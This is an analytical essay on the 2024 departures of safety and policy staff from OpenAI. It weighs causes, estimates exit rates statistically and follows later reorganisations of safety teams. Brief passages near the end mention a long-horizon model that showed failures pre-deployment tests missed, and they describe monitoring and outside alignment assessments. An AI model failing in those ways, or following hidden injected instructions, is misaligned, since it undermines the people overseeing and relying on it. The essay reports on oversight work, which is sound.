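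In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage called his role at OpenAI "essentially my dream job". He gave three reasons for leaving and said he couldn't easily rank them.

He no longer had time for some of the research he cared about, and OpenAI had become so prominent that he found it hard to publish on every topic he thought important. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable for a company and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy, but he said that "for me the constraints have become too much."

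He also wanted to be less biased, which is hard when you work closely with an organisation's people every day. He thought outsiders were right to question policy ideas from companies with money at stake. He particularly wanted to persuade governments that AI was advancing quickly, a warning people often dismiss as hype when it comes from the industry.

His other reason was that he had done much of what he set out to do. He had already told the executives and the board where he saw gaps in OpenAI's readiness for AGI, and he thought he could do more for the world's readiness from outside.

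Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. NBC DFW's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns* quoted this sentence without the explanation that followed it. Brundage didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute the statement, and he distinguished being ready now from being on track to be ready in time. He called whether they were on track a complex question that depended on safety culture, regulation and how hard the technical problems turn out to be. But he thought the remaining gaps were big enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career.

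Brundage may have been angrier than he let on. Lovely, in Obsolete, thought the passage on publishing meant that OpenAI was policing Brundage's work too harshly. He compared this with Altman's reported attempt to remove Helen Toner from the board over a paper she had co-written, which Altman felt was too critical of the company's commitment to safety. Lovely also quoted someone on X who doubted that Brundage had run out of advice for the executives, and concluded that they hadn't been listening.

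That's possible, but Brundage's words are milder. He wrote that the limits were too much for him, which could mean that OpenAI had tightened them or that he now wanted to write things no company would let its staff publish. An adviser can also end up repeating himself even when people listen to him. Brundage encouraged most people who had the chance to work at OpenAI to do so, and the company offered him funding, model access and a promise not to review his work before publication. He hadn't decided whether to accept.

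On the other hand, Brundage thanked Altman, among others, for comments on drafts of the post, and few people would put their harshest criticism of a company in something its chief executive had read in advance.

Meyer thought Brundage's job had shrunk from safety testing methods and current governance questions to AGI alone. Brundage said almost the opposite, thanking his managers for "trusting me with increasing responsibilities". Both could be true, since a more senior title can come with a narrower job.

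### The end of AGI Readiness

Brundage announced the end of his team in the same message. The economic research group, which had recently been part of AGI Readiness, would move under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. The other members would join various teams, and Brundage was working with Achiam to transfer some projects to a new Mission Alignment team.

It's unclear whether OpenAI closed the team because Brundage was leaving or whether he left because it was going to close. He told colleagues that he had "recently made a very difficult decision", which suggests that he chose to go, and he didn't complain about the closure. The company's statement to CNBC praised Brundage and gave no reason for breaking up the team. OpenAI may have built the team around his advisory role and seen no point in keeping it without him. It may also have wanted less of this kind of work, which would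 give other people much more reason to worry about the closure.

Campbell's case is the clearest of the four. The team's closure removed her job, and she named both that and Brundage's exit as reasons for leaving. She repeated under oath that she saw no other job at OpenAI for her kind of work.

Ngo mentioned Brundage but not the team. Data Center Dynamics reported that Ngo "was following his colleague", which makes Brundage's exit sound like the main reason, although Ngo had written that there wasn't one. After three years under Brundage, Ngo found it natural to leave when his manager did. Brundage's exit prompted Ngo's, but it probably affected when Ngo left more than whether he would. He had wanted to work more publicly for some time, and his distrust of the leadership, which he later said was a significant factor, also predated October.

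Adler belonged to the same group, although his farewell doesn't mention it. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he called Brundage his former boss and described Campbell and Ngo as teammates. Brundage thanked him for comments on drafts of the resignation post, so Adler knew about the departure before the public did. He left about three weeks later.

The company had just broken up his team, and he would have had to find a new place at OpenAI to stay. That probably played some part in his decision, though this doesn't prove that he left because of Brundage or the closure.

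Weng wasn't on Brundage's team, and no public evidence connects her departure to its closure. Brundage's argument for leaving also applies less to her. He thought that policy research was more likely to benefit from independence than work on safety and security, which needs access to a company's models and systems. That gave members of his team who agreed with him a reason to leave too, but Weng ran a technical safety team and could have agreed with him without leaving.

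The team's closure doesn't fully explain even the other three departures. Kokotajlo and O'Keefe had left the governance side of OpenAI in April, six months before the closure, and Kokotajlo had told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on research into the risks of AGI. Brundage's complaint about publishing was milder but concerned much the same problem. Ngo fits less well because he recalled having a lot of intellectual freedom, though a researcher can be free to study something without being allowed to publish it.

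Adler also said that OpenAI had become more secretive internally before the closure, and that even on AGI Readiness it was sometimes hard to tell which models were coming and what they would be able to do. It is hard to advise a company well on whether it is ready for its next model without knowing what that model is. He didn't say that this was why he left, but it would have made the work less rewarding for everyone on the team.

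### How one exit could prompt another

Brundage's final message to staff helps explain why losing him could matter so much to his colleagues. Some had told him they were sad to see him go because he was willing to raise concerns. He replied that people overestimate the downsides of speaking up, and that it was "actually your obligation to do so". That advice is easier to follow when a senior colleague is already speaking up.

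An exit can also show people what a colleague thinks. Adler told The Cognitive Revolution that employees often hold back because they misjudge what others at the company believe. He cited Ngo's research on coups, in which uncertainty about other people's views is a big factor. He said OpenAI once had ways for staff to raise concerns anonymously and see how teammates responded, but these stopped being available as the company grew.

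Adler was talking about how employees might use their influence, but the same reasoning seems to apply to resignations. Suppose five people on a team each have doubts, and each thinks the other four are happy. When the most respected of them resigns, the others learn that they weren't alone. Two might then leave because of doubts they have had for a year. The resignation would explain the timing, and the doubts would explain why it affected them and not a contented colleague.

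This fits Ngo and Campbell quite well, since both mentioned Brundage and looked back over about a year of unsettling events. It may also fit Adler. Their doubts may have differed, though. Brundage wrote that recent additions to the board were "steps in the right direction" for safety and security culture, while Campbell later testified that the directors who joined after Altman's return had less safety experience than those they replaced. They may have had different directors in mind, because Kolter, an AI safety researcher, had joined the board only that August.

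### The September resignations

Murati told Altman on the morning of 25 September 2024 that she was leaving, and told the public a few hours later. She wrote that she wanted "to create the time and space to do my own exploration". McGrew and Zoph announced their exits the same day.

Meyer and Goldman (2024) reported in *Mira Murati’s exit sets the stage for OpenAI’s reinvention* that Altman wrote to staff about the three resignations that day. He said the three had decided independently, but that Murati's timing meant "it made sense to now do this all at once" to ensure a smooth handover. If he was right, Murati's decision determined when the other two left but not whether they did, so the shared date is not strong evidence of a common cause.

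Weng fits better with this group than with Brundage's. She was a vice president of research and safety, at about Zoph's level, and she resigned a little over six weeks after him. Like Murati, she wrote that she wanted to explore something new. She then co-founded Murati's start-up, along with Zoph and Schulman.

The start-up is the best evidence that Murati's exit prompted Weng's. Data Center Dynamics reported in November that Murati had left to start a company, and that the executives who had quit OpenAI "also took colleagues with them", though it didn't name them. Weng could have resigned knowing Murati's plans. Or she could have left because she was tired, as her wish to "reset" suggests, and heard from Murati a month later. As far as the available accounts show, she has never publicly said which happened.

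The September exits do much less to explain why the other three left. Transformer described the executives as people "not primarily focused on AI safety", and none of Ngo, Campbell or Adler mentioned them on leaving. Murati had often settled arguments between safety researchers and the commercial side, so safety-minded staff may have felt more exposed without her, though this is only a guess.

Ngo called the leadership untrustworthy. According to Khaleej Times, Murati testified in 2026 that Altman was "creating chaos" and was at times deceptive with her and others. (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* says she blamed Musk for the chaos, which looks like a mistake.) Distrust of the leadership might therefore connect an executive and a policy researcher who otherwise had little to do with each other, but Murati's testimony doesn't prove that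 she resigned over it.

### The plan to restructure

In September 2024, Altman told staff that a restructuring would come with the next phase of the company. Reuters then reported, on the day Murati resigned, that OpenAI planned to become a benefit corporation, make the nonprofit a minority shareholder and remove the cap on investors' profits. Meyer and Goldman added that Altman would apparently own equity in OpenAI for the first time.

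In early October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion and obtained a $4 billion line of credit. It expected to lose about $5 billion that year on revenue of $3.7 billion, according to NBC DFW. With losses that large, OpenAI badly needed investors and could hardly ignore the reported condition that it restructure.

The timing fits the view that the plan caused the autumn exits. Brundage announced his departure about three weeks after the funding round, and the four left over the next five weeks. By then, OpenAI's chief executive had told staff about the plan.

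Yet neither Brundage nor any of the four gave the plan as a reason at the time. In 2019, when OpenAI set up its for-profit arm, Brundage wrote that he had been concerned because OpenAI's nonprofit status was part of what had attracted him, but that looking into the safeguards had changed his mind. A plan to remove the nonprofit's control would presumably have revived that concern. Lovely suspected that it had, but he inferred this from the dates.

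At least one former employee criticised the plan. Jeffrey Wu, who had worked on AGI safety, told Vox in September that "the original nonprofit has been disempowered" and that its mission now seemed fully aligned with profit. Wu had left in July, before the news broke, so the reported plan can't have caused his exit. But his criticism shows that a former employee could object publicly, and that the issue was already a concern among safety researchers.

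| | At the time of leaving | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage | Didn't mention the plan | Lovely suspected a link in October 2024 |
| Weng | Didn't mention it | No known public objection |
| Ngo | Didn't mention it, though it may be among the "events of the last twelve months" | Joined the April 2025 court brief |
| Campbell | Didn't mention it, though it may be among the "shifts" | Joined the brief, then testified in 2026 |
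| Adler | Didn't mention it | Joined the brief and argued against the plan in a podcast |

Adler gave the fullest explanation of his objection. When he applied to OpenAI, interviewers asked him which parts of the charter he agreed and disagreed with, and he took it very seriously. He was especially impressed by the promise to help, rather than race, a rival that shared OpenAI's values and was close to AGI. He told The Cognitive Revolution that it mattered whether the nonprofit kept control, not whether it survived or was well funded. He argued that nobody would have a reason to remove that control if it had no effect on the business.

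The argument is reasonable, but investors might also want to remove a control that had never affected a decision, in case it affected one later. They had good reason to worry after November 2023.

Adler made the argument in 2025, while OpenAI was changing its plans. The company announced in May that the nonprofit would keep control and completed the conversion in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. Campbell's testimony came later still. *OpenAI CEO's integrity challenged in US trial over charitable breach claims* (Swift, 2026) described a former safety employee who saw the company drift away from its nonprofit mission, but that drift took place over several years and is distinct from the plan that became public in September 2024.

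Ngo's silence about the restructuring is the most informative. He had asked people to take his farewell literally, and he gave several reasons for leaving. He had an obvious opportunity to name the restructuring if it was one of the main ones. Campbell also gave specific reasons and didn't mention the restructuring. Adler gave no reasons at all, so his silence about it shows very little.

The plan also affected everyone at OpenAI, and most of the roughly 1,700 people there stayed. It could still have led people who had joined because of the nonprofit to leave, but their attachment to the nonprofit would then be an essential part of the explanation. At most, the plan seems to have added to doubts that Ngo and Campbell already had.

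The same is true of OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed on 29 September. The bill would have required companies training the largest models to put a safety plan on record, and could have made them liable if they acted unreasonably and their model caused a catastrophe. Adler later said he was "pretty disappointed" by OpenAI's position and didn't find most of its reasons convincing. For someone who worked on AI regulation, the company's opposition could easily have mattered as much as its legal structure, but none of the four mentioned the bill when they left.

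### Vesting dates and the share sale

The dates may simply reflect vesting schedules. Employees often wait for their next instalment of equity to vest before they leave, and at some technology companies this happens in the middle of February, May, August and November. Weng's and Ngo's last day was 15 November, and Adler left at about the same time. Saunders had resigned on 15 February, and Sutskever and Leike on 14 May.

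There is no good public source for OpenAI's 2024 vesting dates or these four people's equity grants, so the pattern is only suggestive. It is also easy to find a pattern by picking the exits that fit. Brundage left three weeks before the supposed vesting date and Campbell about two weeks after it. Adler had joined in December 2020, so he left a few weeks short of four years, an odd choice if he was waiting for a standard four-year grant to finish vesting. 15 November was also a Friday, and people often finish jobs on Fridays.

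The share sale in late 2024 is no better as an explanation, because no good source shows whether any of the four took part or planned their departure around it. If OpenAI still let former employees sell much less than current ones, someone with a lot to sell would have had a reason to stay until the sale was over. Selling shares would also have made it easier to leave.

Even a confirmed vesting date would explain only why several people left in the same week. Hundreds of employees would have received equity on that date, and nearly all of them would have stayed.

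### One group of four, or three and one

The table sets the possible causes against the four people. "Stated" means that the person gave it as a reason.

| Possible cause | Weng | Ngo | Campbell | Adler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage's exit | No sign of a link | Stated, as one reason among several | Stated | Likely, from his job and the dates |
| End of AGI Readiness | No sign of a link | Possible | Stated, and repeated under oath | Likely, since it was his last team |
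| September resignations | Plausible, since she joined Murati's start-up | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Restructuring and funding | No sign of a link | Possible, but he objected publicly only later | Possible, but she objected publicly only later | Possible, but he objected publicly only later |
| Vesting or share sale | Possible for the date, no good source | Possible for the date, no good source | Weak | Possible for the date, no good source |

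No cause fits all four exits. The restructuring comes closest to a shared background, because all four worked at OpenAI when news of it became public, but there is no sign that it mattered to Weng. She later helped found a for-profit AI company and then returned to OpenAI after it had finished restructuring, which suggests that the change was not why she left.

The evidence therefore suggests that three policy and safety researchers from Brundage's circle left for connected reasons, and that one research executive left in the same weeks by coincidence. Campbell's link to the group is about as strong as this kind of evidence allows. Ngo described a connection to Brundage himself, though his other reasons for leaving were probably more important. The case for including Adler rests on where he worked and when he left, so he would no longer belong in the group if he said he had decided to leave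 in the summer.

For those three, the best explanation is that the exits had a shared cause and that one also prompted another. Doubts had built up over months, and then Brundage left and the team closed, which made it harder to stay. If Brundage had stayed and kept the team, Campbell would probably have remained at OpenAI for longer. Ngo might well have left anyway, but perhaps not that November. Weng would most likely have made the same decision.

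## Whether the numbers show a second wave

Ngo, Campbell and probably Adler left for connected reasons, but the rate of departures from OpenAI could still have been no higher than before. For there to be a second wave, departures would have to slow after the earlier exits and then clearly rise. Both changes are hard to detect in such a small group, where one extra resignation can change the apparent trend.

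### Kokotajlo's count

In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left. He described a slow and steady exodus over the year.

It's unclear how Kokotajlo counted. The published interview has no list of the 30 and no starting date, and he probably relied on memory and on friends who still worked at OpenAI. OpenAI neither disputed nor confirmed either number in its reply, which Goldman added a day later.

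The names that journalists collected roughly support Kokotajlo's figures, which imply that 14 people left. By late August, at least 16 people who worked on safety or governance had left, or 17 if Carroll Wainwright had gone by then. Kokotajlo may not have counted O'Keefe, who worked on governance, or Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI reportedly fired, and new hires may have replaced one or two others. His figures are round, so the difference is no reason to distrust him.

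The bigger problem is how Fortune later reported Kokotajlo's estimate. He estimated that 14 of 30 AGI safety staff had left, or 47%. Fortune (2024) described this as "half the company's AI safety staff" in September and "around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff" in October. Both phrases seem to include the people who worked on the safety of current products. Weng's team alone had more than 80 members in November, according to News Minimalist's *OpenAI safety researcher Lilian Weng announces departure after seven years*. Adding them to Kokotajlo's 30 makes the 14 exits about 13% of the total.

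### Exits by month

The table sorts the 22 known exits of 2024 by month. Ten of them have no exact month, which matters a lot here.

| Month in 2024 | Technical safety | Policy and governance |
|---|---|---|
| January | – | – |
| February | Saunders | – |
| March | – | – |
| April | – | Kokotajlo, O'Keefe |
| May | Sutskever, Leike | – |
| June | – | – |
| July | Wu | – |
| August | Schulman | – |
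| September | – | – |
| October | – | Brundage |
| November | Weng | Ngo, Adler, Campbell |
| Unclear, by mid-May | Aschenbrenner, Izmailov, Lowe | – |
| Unclear, mid-May to late August | Bills, Burda, Burns, Kirchner, Markov, Uesato | – |
| Unclear, after mid-May | Wainwright | – |

Some of the dates are soft too. Gizmodo, for instance, took O'Keefe's from his LinkedIn profile.

At least eight people left in under three and a half months between mid-May and late August, or about 2.4 a month. They were Wu, Schulman and six others whose exits can be dated only to that period. The summer looks quiet if those six are left out. Five people left in October and November, including Weng, which is 2.5 a month. So there was no real lull between May and October, and it didn't feel like one at the time either. *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) appeared on 6 August.

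There was a shorter gap of about eight weeks between late August and 23 October, when Brundage announced his exit. Nobody on the list is known to have left during it, although Wainwright might have. If the remaining 16 people had kept leaving at the earlier pace, about two would have left in that time, and the chance of nobody leaving would have been only about 10%. The gap is therefore mildly surprising, but journalists could easily have missed a junior researcher who left in September, and one such exit would make it unremarkable.

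### What ordinary turnover looks like

To judge whether the autumn departures were unusual, you need to know how many people would have left anyway. The best-known figures come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles. SignalFire (2025) calculated what share of employees who had joined at least two years earlier were still there at the end of their second year. OpenAI had kept 67%, a smaller share than Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

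If people leave at a constant rate, keeping 67% after 24 months means losing about 1.7% a month. At that rate, OpenAI would have lost about 13 people a month at the time of the board crisis and about 29 a month by October 2024, simply because it had grown. But growth can't explain the losses from the AGI safety group, which was shrinking.

Other measures give a similar answer or a lower one. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) found that just over 52% of engineers at established technology companies stayed for four years, which means about 1.4% left each month. It excluded the newer AI labs because they hadn't existed long enough. SignalFire (2026) reported attrition of about 9% among engineers at 12 large technology companies, presumably per year, or 0.8% a month. Across the American economy, an average of 2.1% of workers quit each month in 2024 and 3.3% left for any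 reason (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025), but that includes restaurants and shops, where people change jobs far more often. For an AI company, 1.5% a month is a reasonable guess.

Departures from OpenAI itself also provide some evidence. One outside tally lists at least 56 full-time employees who left between the board crisis and late September 2024, out of about 770 employed when the crisis began. That is only 0.7% a month, though the tally is surely incomplete. Nineteen of the 56 had worked on the Superalignment team or closely with it. Outsiders pay more attention when a safety researcher leaves than when a recruiter does, which inflates the researchers' share of the tally. Still, a third of the known exits came from a group that made up perhaps 4% of the company, and attention is unlikely to explain all of that difference.

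### OpenAI and its rivals

Reports have misstated SignalFire's definition of retention. Fortune (2025) described the figures as retention of "employees hired over the last two years", which would count someone who joined last month as retained. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* described them as the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still there two years later, which is much closer to what SignalFire measured.

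Even with the right definition, the figure is nearly useless for measuring the autumn exits. Ngo and Campbell joined in 2021 and left in November 2024, but both count as retained because departures after three years' service don't affect the figure.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports a newer analysis by the British company Zeki Data that compares hiring with departures. It covers 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies but leaves out managers and executives, so it would probably exclude Weng and may also exclude policy staff.

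| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff still there after two years (SignalFire) | 67% | 80% | 78% | 64% |
| Monthly leaving rate this implies | 1.7% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| Researchers and engineers hired for each one who left (Nolan) | 5.7 (2025) | 22 (2025) | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 3 (2025) |

The number of hires per leaver depends as much on hiring as on leaving. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 researchers and lose 100 in a year. If one hires 570 and the other 200, their ratios are 5.7 and 2, even though their researchers were equally likely to leave. OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by about 97% a year since 2022. With a ratio of 5.7, that growth implies that roughly 1.2% of staff leave each month, though the two figures cover different periods. OpenAI could therefore have a high ratio even with fairly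 ordinary turnover.

The answer also depends on which employees are counted. SignalFire reported in August 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were hiring engineers only two to three times as fast as they lost them, far below Zeki's ratios for OpenAI and Anthropic. SignalFire looked at engineers in general, while Zeki looked at a more specialised group.

None of these sources separates safety staff from everyone else, so they can't show whether safety researchers left OpenAI faster than they left its rivals. DeepMind hired about 12 people for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Current and former staff blamed better offers elsewhere and low morale, among other things, and Zeki's founder noted that the decline coincided with tighter rules on publishing. Brundage and Kokotajlo had also complained about publishing at OpenAI, but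 researchers may dislike such rules whether or not they work on safety.

### How unusual four exits were

Kokotajlo's numbers imply that roughly 7.6% of the group left each month, assuming the 14 exits took place over the eight months from January to August and the group averaged 23 members, halfway between 30 and 16. At that rate, only about 15% of the group would have remained after two years, compared with the 67% that SignalFire found for OpenAI as a whole.

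At the same rate, we would expect 2.4 exits among 16 people over October and November. There were four (Brundage, Ngo, Campbell and Adler). Could chance explain the difference?

If people leave independently of each other, the Poisson formula gives the chance of exactly k exits as e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!, where λ is the expected number. For λ = 2.4, the chances of zero, one, two and three exits are about 9%, 22%, 26% and 21%, which leaves about a 22% chance of four or more. The chance of five or more, the count if Weng is included, is about 10%. Neither count is unusual enough to show that people had started leaving faster.

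Ordinary turnover is unlikely to explain the departures. At 1.5% a month, a group of 16 would lose an average of about 0.5 people in two months, and the chance of four or more leaving would be about 0.15%. Even at 3.3% a month, the national rate for leaving a job for any reason, the chance would be only about 2%.

The autumn departures look unusual compared with ordinary turnover, but not compared with the rate at which AGI safety staff had been leaving since the start of the year. At first glance, this suggests a continuing loss of staff rather than a second wave.

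But this is weak evidence against a second wave, because a group of 16 is too small for the test to detect much. Six people would have had to leave in two months for the chance to fall below 5%. Even if the leaving rate had doubled to about 15% a month, there would have been a 64% chance of fewer than six exits. Four exits are about 1.4 times as likely at the doubled rate as at the old one, so they are slight evidence of a rise.

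The earlier rate is uncertain too, since it comes from only 14 exits. Allowing for that raises the 23% to about 27%.

The calculation also assumes that nobody's exit affected anyone else's, which is almost certainly false for Brundage's colleagues. Linked exits cluster more often than independent ones, even at the same average rate. The 0.15% figure therefore rules out four unrelated people happening to leave an ordinary company at the same time, but not an ordinary company closing one small team and losing several of its members.

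### Whom and when to count

The result also depends on choices that nobody can make with much confidence. The table uses a rate of 7.6% a month for the earlier drain and 1.5% a month for ordinary turnover.

| Assumptions | Expected exits | Exits counted | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier drain, 16 people, October and November | 2.4 | 4 | 23% |
| The same, with September added | 3.7 | 4 | 50% |
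| The same, but only 23 October to 30 November | 1.6 | 4 | 7% |
| October and November, but new hires bring the group to 25 | 3.8 | 4 | 53% |
| October and November, 16 people, plus two exits nobody announced | 2.4 | 6 | 4% |
| Ordinary turnover, 16 people, October and November | 0.5 | 4 | 0.15% |
| Ordinary turnover, with Weng and a team of 80 added | 2.9 | 5 | 16% |

The window matters because people chose it after seeing the exits. Counting only from the day Brundage resigned to the day Campbell published her farewell makes the exits look striking, as a window drawn that tightly would for almost any cluster. Adding September, when nobody is known to have left, makes four exits look normal. Using October and November is a compromise, but that window was also chosen after the exits were known.

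Unannounced exits could push the result the other way. Adler did not announce his until January 2025, so a December count would have found three exits instead of four. Others may never have reached the press. Fortune's (2025) story on the court brief lists twelve former employees, including Neil Chowdhury, Gretchen Krueger and Girish Sastry, none of whom appears in Transformer's November 2024 list of leavers. Two more exits that autumn would have made the total look unusual even compared with the earlier departures.

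Adding Weng's exit raises the departure rate only if her team of more than 80 people is left out of the calculation. They should be included, since they could have left too. Five exits from nearly 100 people in two months are quite compatible with ordinary turnover. That count is probably too low, though, because junior members of her team could have left without anyone reporting it.

The most important uncertainty is whether Kokotajlo's 16 included the four policy staff. He may have counted them, since he had worked on governance himself. But the people Goldman named were technical researchers, and her story described AGI safety as techniques for keeping a future system from causing a catastrophe. If the 16 were all technical staff, none of them is known to have left in October or November, though two or three would have left at the earlier rate.

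Technical departures may have slowed just as policy departures picked up. At least 14 technical researchers left between February and August, and Weng is the only one known to have left in the autumn. The policy side lost Kokotajlo and O'Keefe in April, and later lost four more people in under six weeks.

This is the best numerical case for a second wave, but the wave would be limited to one small part of the company. The lull before it is also less clear than it looks, because Krueger and Sastry, who had both worked on policy, left between the board crisis and late September 2024. Counting them, the policy side had lost at least four people in the ten months before Brundage resigned. Four more exits in under six weeks is still a sharp rise, and about what you would expect when a company closes the team that most of those people worked on.

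## Who took over the work

Weng had "extremely high confidence" that Safety Systems would thrive without her, while Campbell could see no place at OpenAI for someone continuing her research. Both views can now be checked against two years of events, but headcount alone isn't enough to judge them. A team can lose influence over launches without losing staff, or stop working on a subject even though it still has that influence.

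### Safety Systems

Johannes Heidecke, who joined OpenAI in 2021 as an AI safety analyst, succeeded Weng as head of safety systems in 2024 after she left, according to Zeff (2026) in the 10 July WIRED story *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* lists alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities among his areas of work. When Andrea Vallone, who ran the team that shaped how ChatGPT responds to people in a mental health crisis, decided to leave in late 2025, OpenAI had her staff report to Heidecke until it found a replacement, according to WIRED's *A Research Leader Behind ChatGPT’s Mental Health Work Is Leaving OpenAI*.

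For about a year and a half, Weng's confidence looked justified, at least from outside. In July 2026, Heidecke told staff that he was leaving too. OpenAI had just reorganised its safety teams to bring them closer to research, but Zeff gives no reason for Heidecke's departure. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. By 18 August a spokesperson was calling Jain "our head of safety", so her appointment may no longer be temporary.

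Chen argued that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. The argument has some merit, since a problem is usually easier to fix during training than a week before release. The usual objection is that a safety team inside the research division has less power to delay a product, because its head may have to ask the boss to hold up the boss's own model. That conflict remains, but Glaese's background in alignment makes it less worrying than it would be under someone who had only built products.

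Chen also admitted in the memo that faster training and shorter release cycles had left OpenAI with "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before." This suggests that the team was not thriving, although it may have been in good shape and still had too much to do.

David Robinson's resignation is harder to reconcile with Weng's optimism. He had led transparency work on the safety team and written the safety reports for 12 launches. In October 2026 he wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next with too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

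Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, first while Weng led Safety Systems and then for almost two years after she left. He complained about the company's pace and culture, and there is no evidence that he blamed her departure or thought her successor had done worse.

Weng returned to OpenAI in the same month that Heidecke's exit became public, to support internal research rather than run her old team.

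### Preparedness

Sources disagree about who ran Preparedness when Weng left. OpenAI had moved Madry to another research job in July 2024, as Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. Obsolete names Joaquin Quiñonero Candela as Madry's successor, while Tech Digest reports that Candela and Weng temporarily took over oversight together. The accounts could both be true if Candela had the title and Weng shared the oversight alongside her main job. Her exit would then have left Candela in sole charge.

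| Period | Who was in charge | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Madry | OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning |
| July to November 2024 | Candela, with Weng sharing oversight and Tejal Patwardhan managing daily work | Weng left OpenAI |
| November 2024 to about March 2025 | Candela | He became an "intern" on a healthcare team and later led recruiting |
| April 2025 to February 2026 | Several teams shared the work | OpenAI advertised for a new head in December 2025 |
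| February to July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro, hired from Anthropic | He moved to work on recursive self-improvement |
| Since late July 2026 | Separate leads for different risks, under Jain | OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team |

OpenAI offered $555,000 a year plus equity for the post it advertised in December 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The high salary is some evidence that the company cared about this work. But when Altman announced the opening, he mentioned users' mental health alongside cybersecurity, and mental health was not among the catastrophic risks that OpenAI set up Preparedness to address in 2023.

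When Scandinaro accepted the job, he warned of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and wrote that there was "not much time", according to *OpenAI poached its new safety executive from Anthropic*. About five months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded his team. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the claim and included OpenAI's denial. A company spokesperson said OpenAI had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain.

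Both sides describe the same arrangement and disagree mostly about the word "disbanded". Specialists who sit near the engineers may spot problems sooner, and a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and forget them. But a model that is fairly good at both hacking and acting alone may be dangerous in a way that a specialist in either area would miss. Somebody has to combine the two assessments, and Jain presumably does this alongside the job's other duties.

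None of this shows that Weng's exit weakened Preparedness. The biggest changes came well before or long after she left, and OpenAI had other reasons to reorganise, including a planned stock market listing.

### Policy research and AGI readiness

The half of the AGI Readiness team that stayed at OpenAI took other jobs there. Brundage planned to hand some projects to Achiam's Mission Alignment team, but there is no public list of them. Altman had announced Mission Alignment on 25 September 2024, a month before AGI Readiness closed, so he probably didn't create it as a replacement.

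Accounts of Mission Alignment's work vary widely. The Next Web called it Superalignment's successor, and *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* explained its work by quoting a job advert for OpenAI's Alignment team, which does technical research on getting models to follow human intent. This looks like a confusion between two teams with similar names. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* says the team existed to promote the company's mission. TechCrunch, as quoted by Ftrain, said OpenAI designed it to communicate the mission to staff and the public.

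If that is right, Mission Alignment was an odd place for research on whether anyone is ready for AGI. OpenAI disbanded the team in early 2026 and moved its seven employees to other teams. Achiam became chief futurist, a role much like the one Ngo had held, and said he would study how the world would change in response to AI. In July he announced that he was leaving after nearly nine years. He told staff that no single incident had prompted his decision and that he planned to keep working on safe AI outside a major lab, according to AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026). Brundage and Campbell had said much the same in 2024.

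Campbell's team had a broader remit than her farewell suggests. In *Rosie Campbell*, a Roots of Progress Institute profile in her own words, she confirms that she led the Policy Frontiers team and says it aimed to anticipate "neglected but important AI policy issues". The issues she lists are the governance of AI agents, the effect of AI on how people form beliefs, and the ethics of digital minds.

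OpenAI has continued to work on agents. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to work on its own for long periods. Staff who used it internally found new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access and, before restoring it, wrote tests based on the failures, trained the model to behave better over long tasks, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. OpenAI's *Safety* page also lists Control Room, a tool from November 2026 for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

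Testing has also continued, and some of it now involves outsiders. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently assess the company's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The rules cover disputes, conflicts of interest, conversations with employees and when the assessors can publish. Campbell had asked in her farewell how far such tests can go as an approach to safety. Improving the tests doesn't resolve her question, but outside assessors are freer than employees to say when the tests fall short.

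Digital minds are the exception, since none of these publications covers whether an AI system could have experiences that matter morally. OpenAI may still have researched this elsewhere or kept the work private.

Campbell said there was no place for her at OpenAI to continue her kind of work, and that has proved fairly accurate. She never said that the company would stop working on agents or dangerous capabilities. OpenAI kept much of the engineering work that makes its own agents safer, but it closed both of the teams where a policy researcher might have studied what rules every company's agents should follow.

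### French-Owen's account and the critics

In July 2025, Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had just left OpenAI, wrote that safety was "more of a thing than you might guess" from reading the company's critics. He said a large number of people were building safety systems, mostly for what he called practical risks, such as hate speech, self-harm, biological weapons and prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model). Some studied theoretical risks, including AI that seeks power or rapidly improves itself, but he said these were not the focus.

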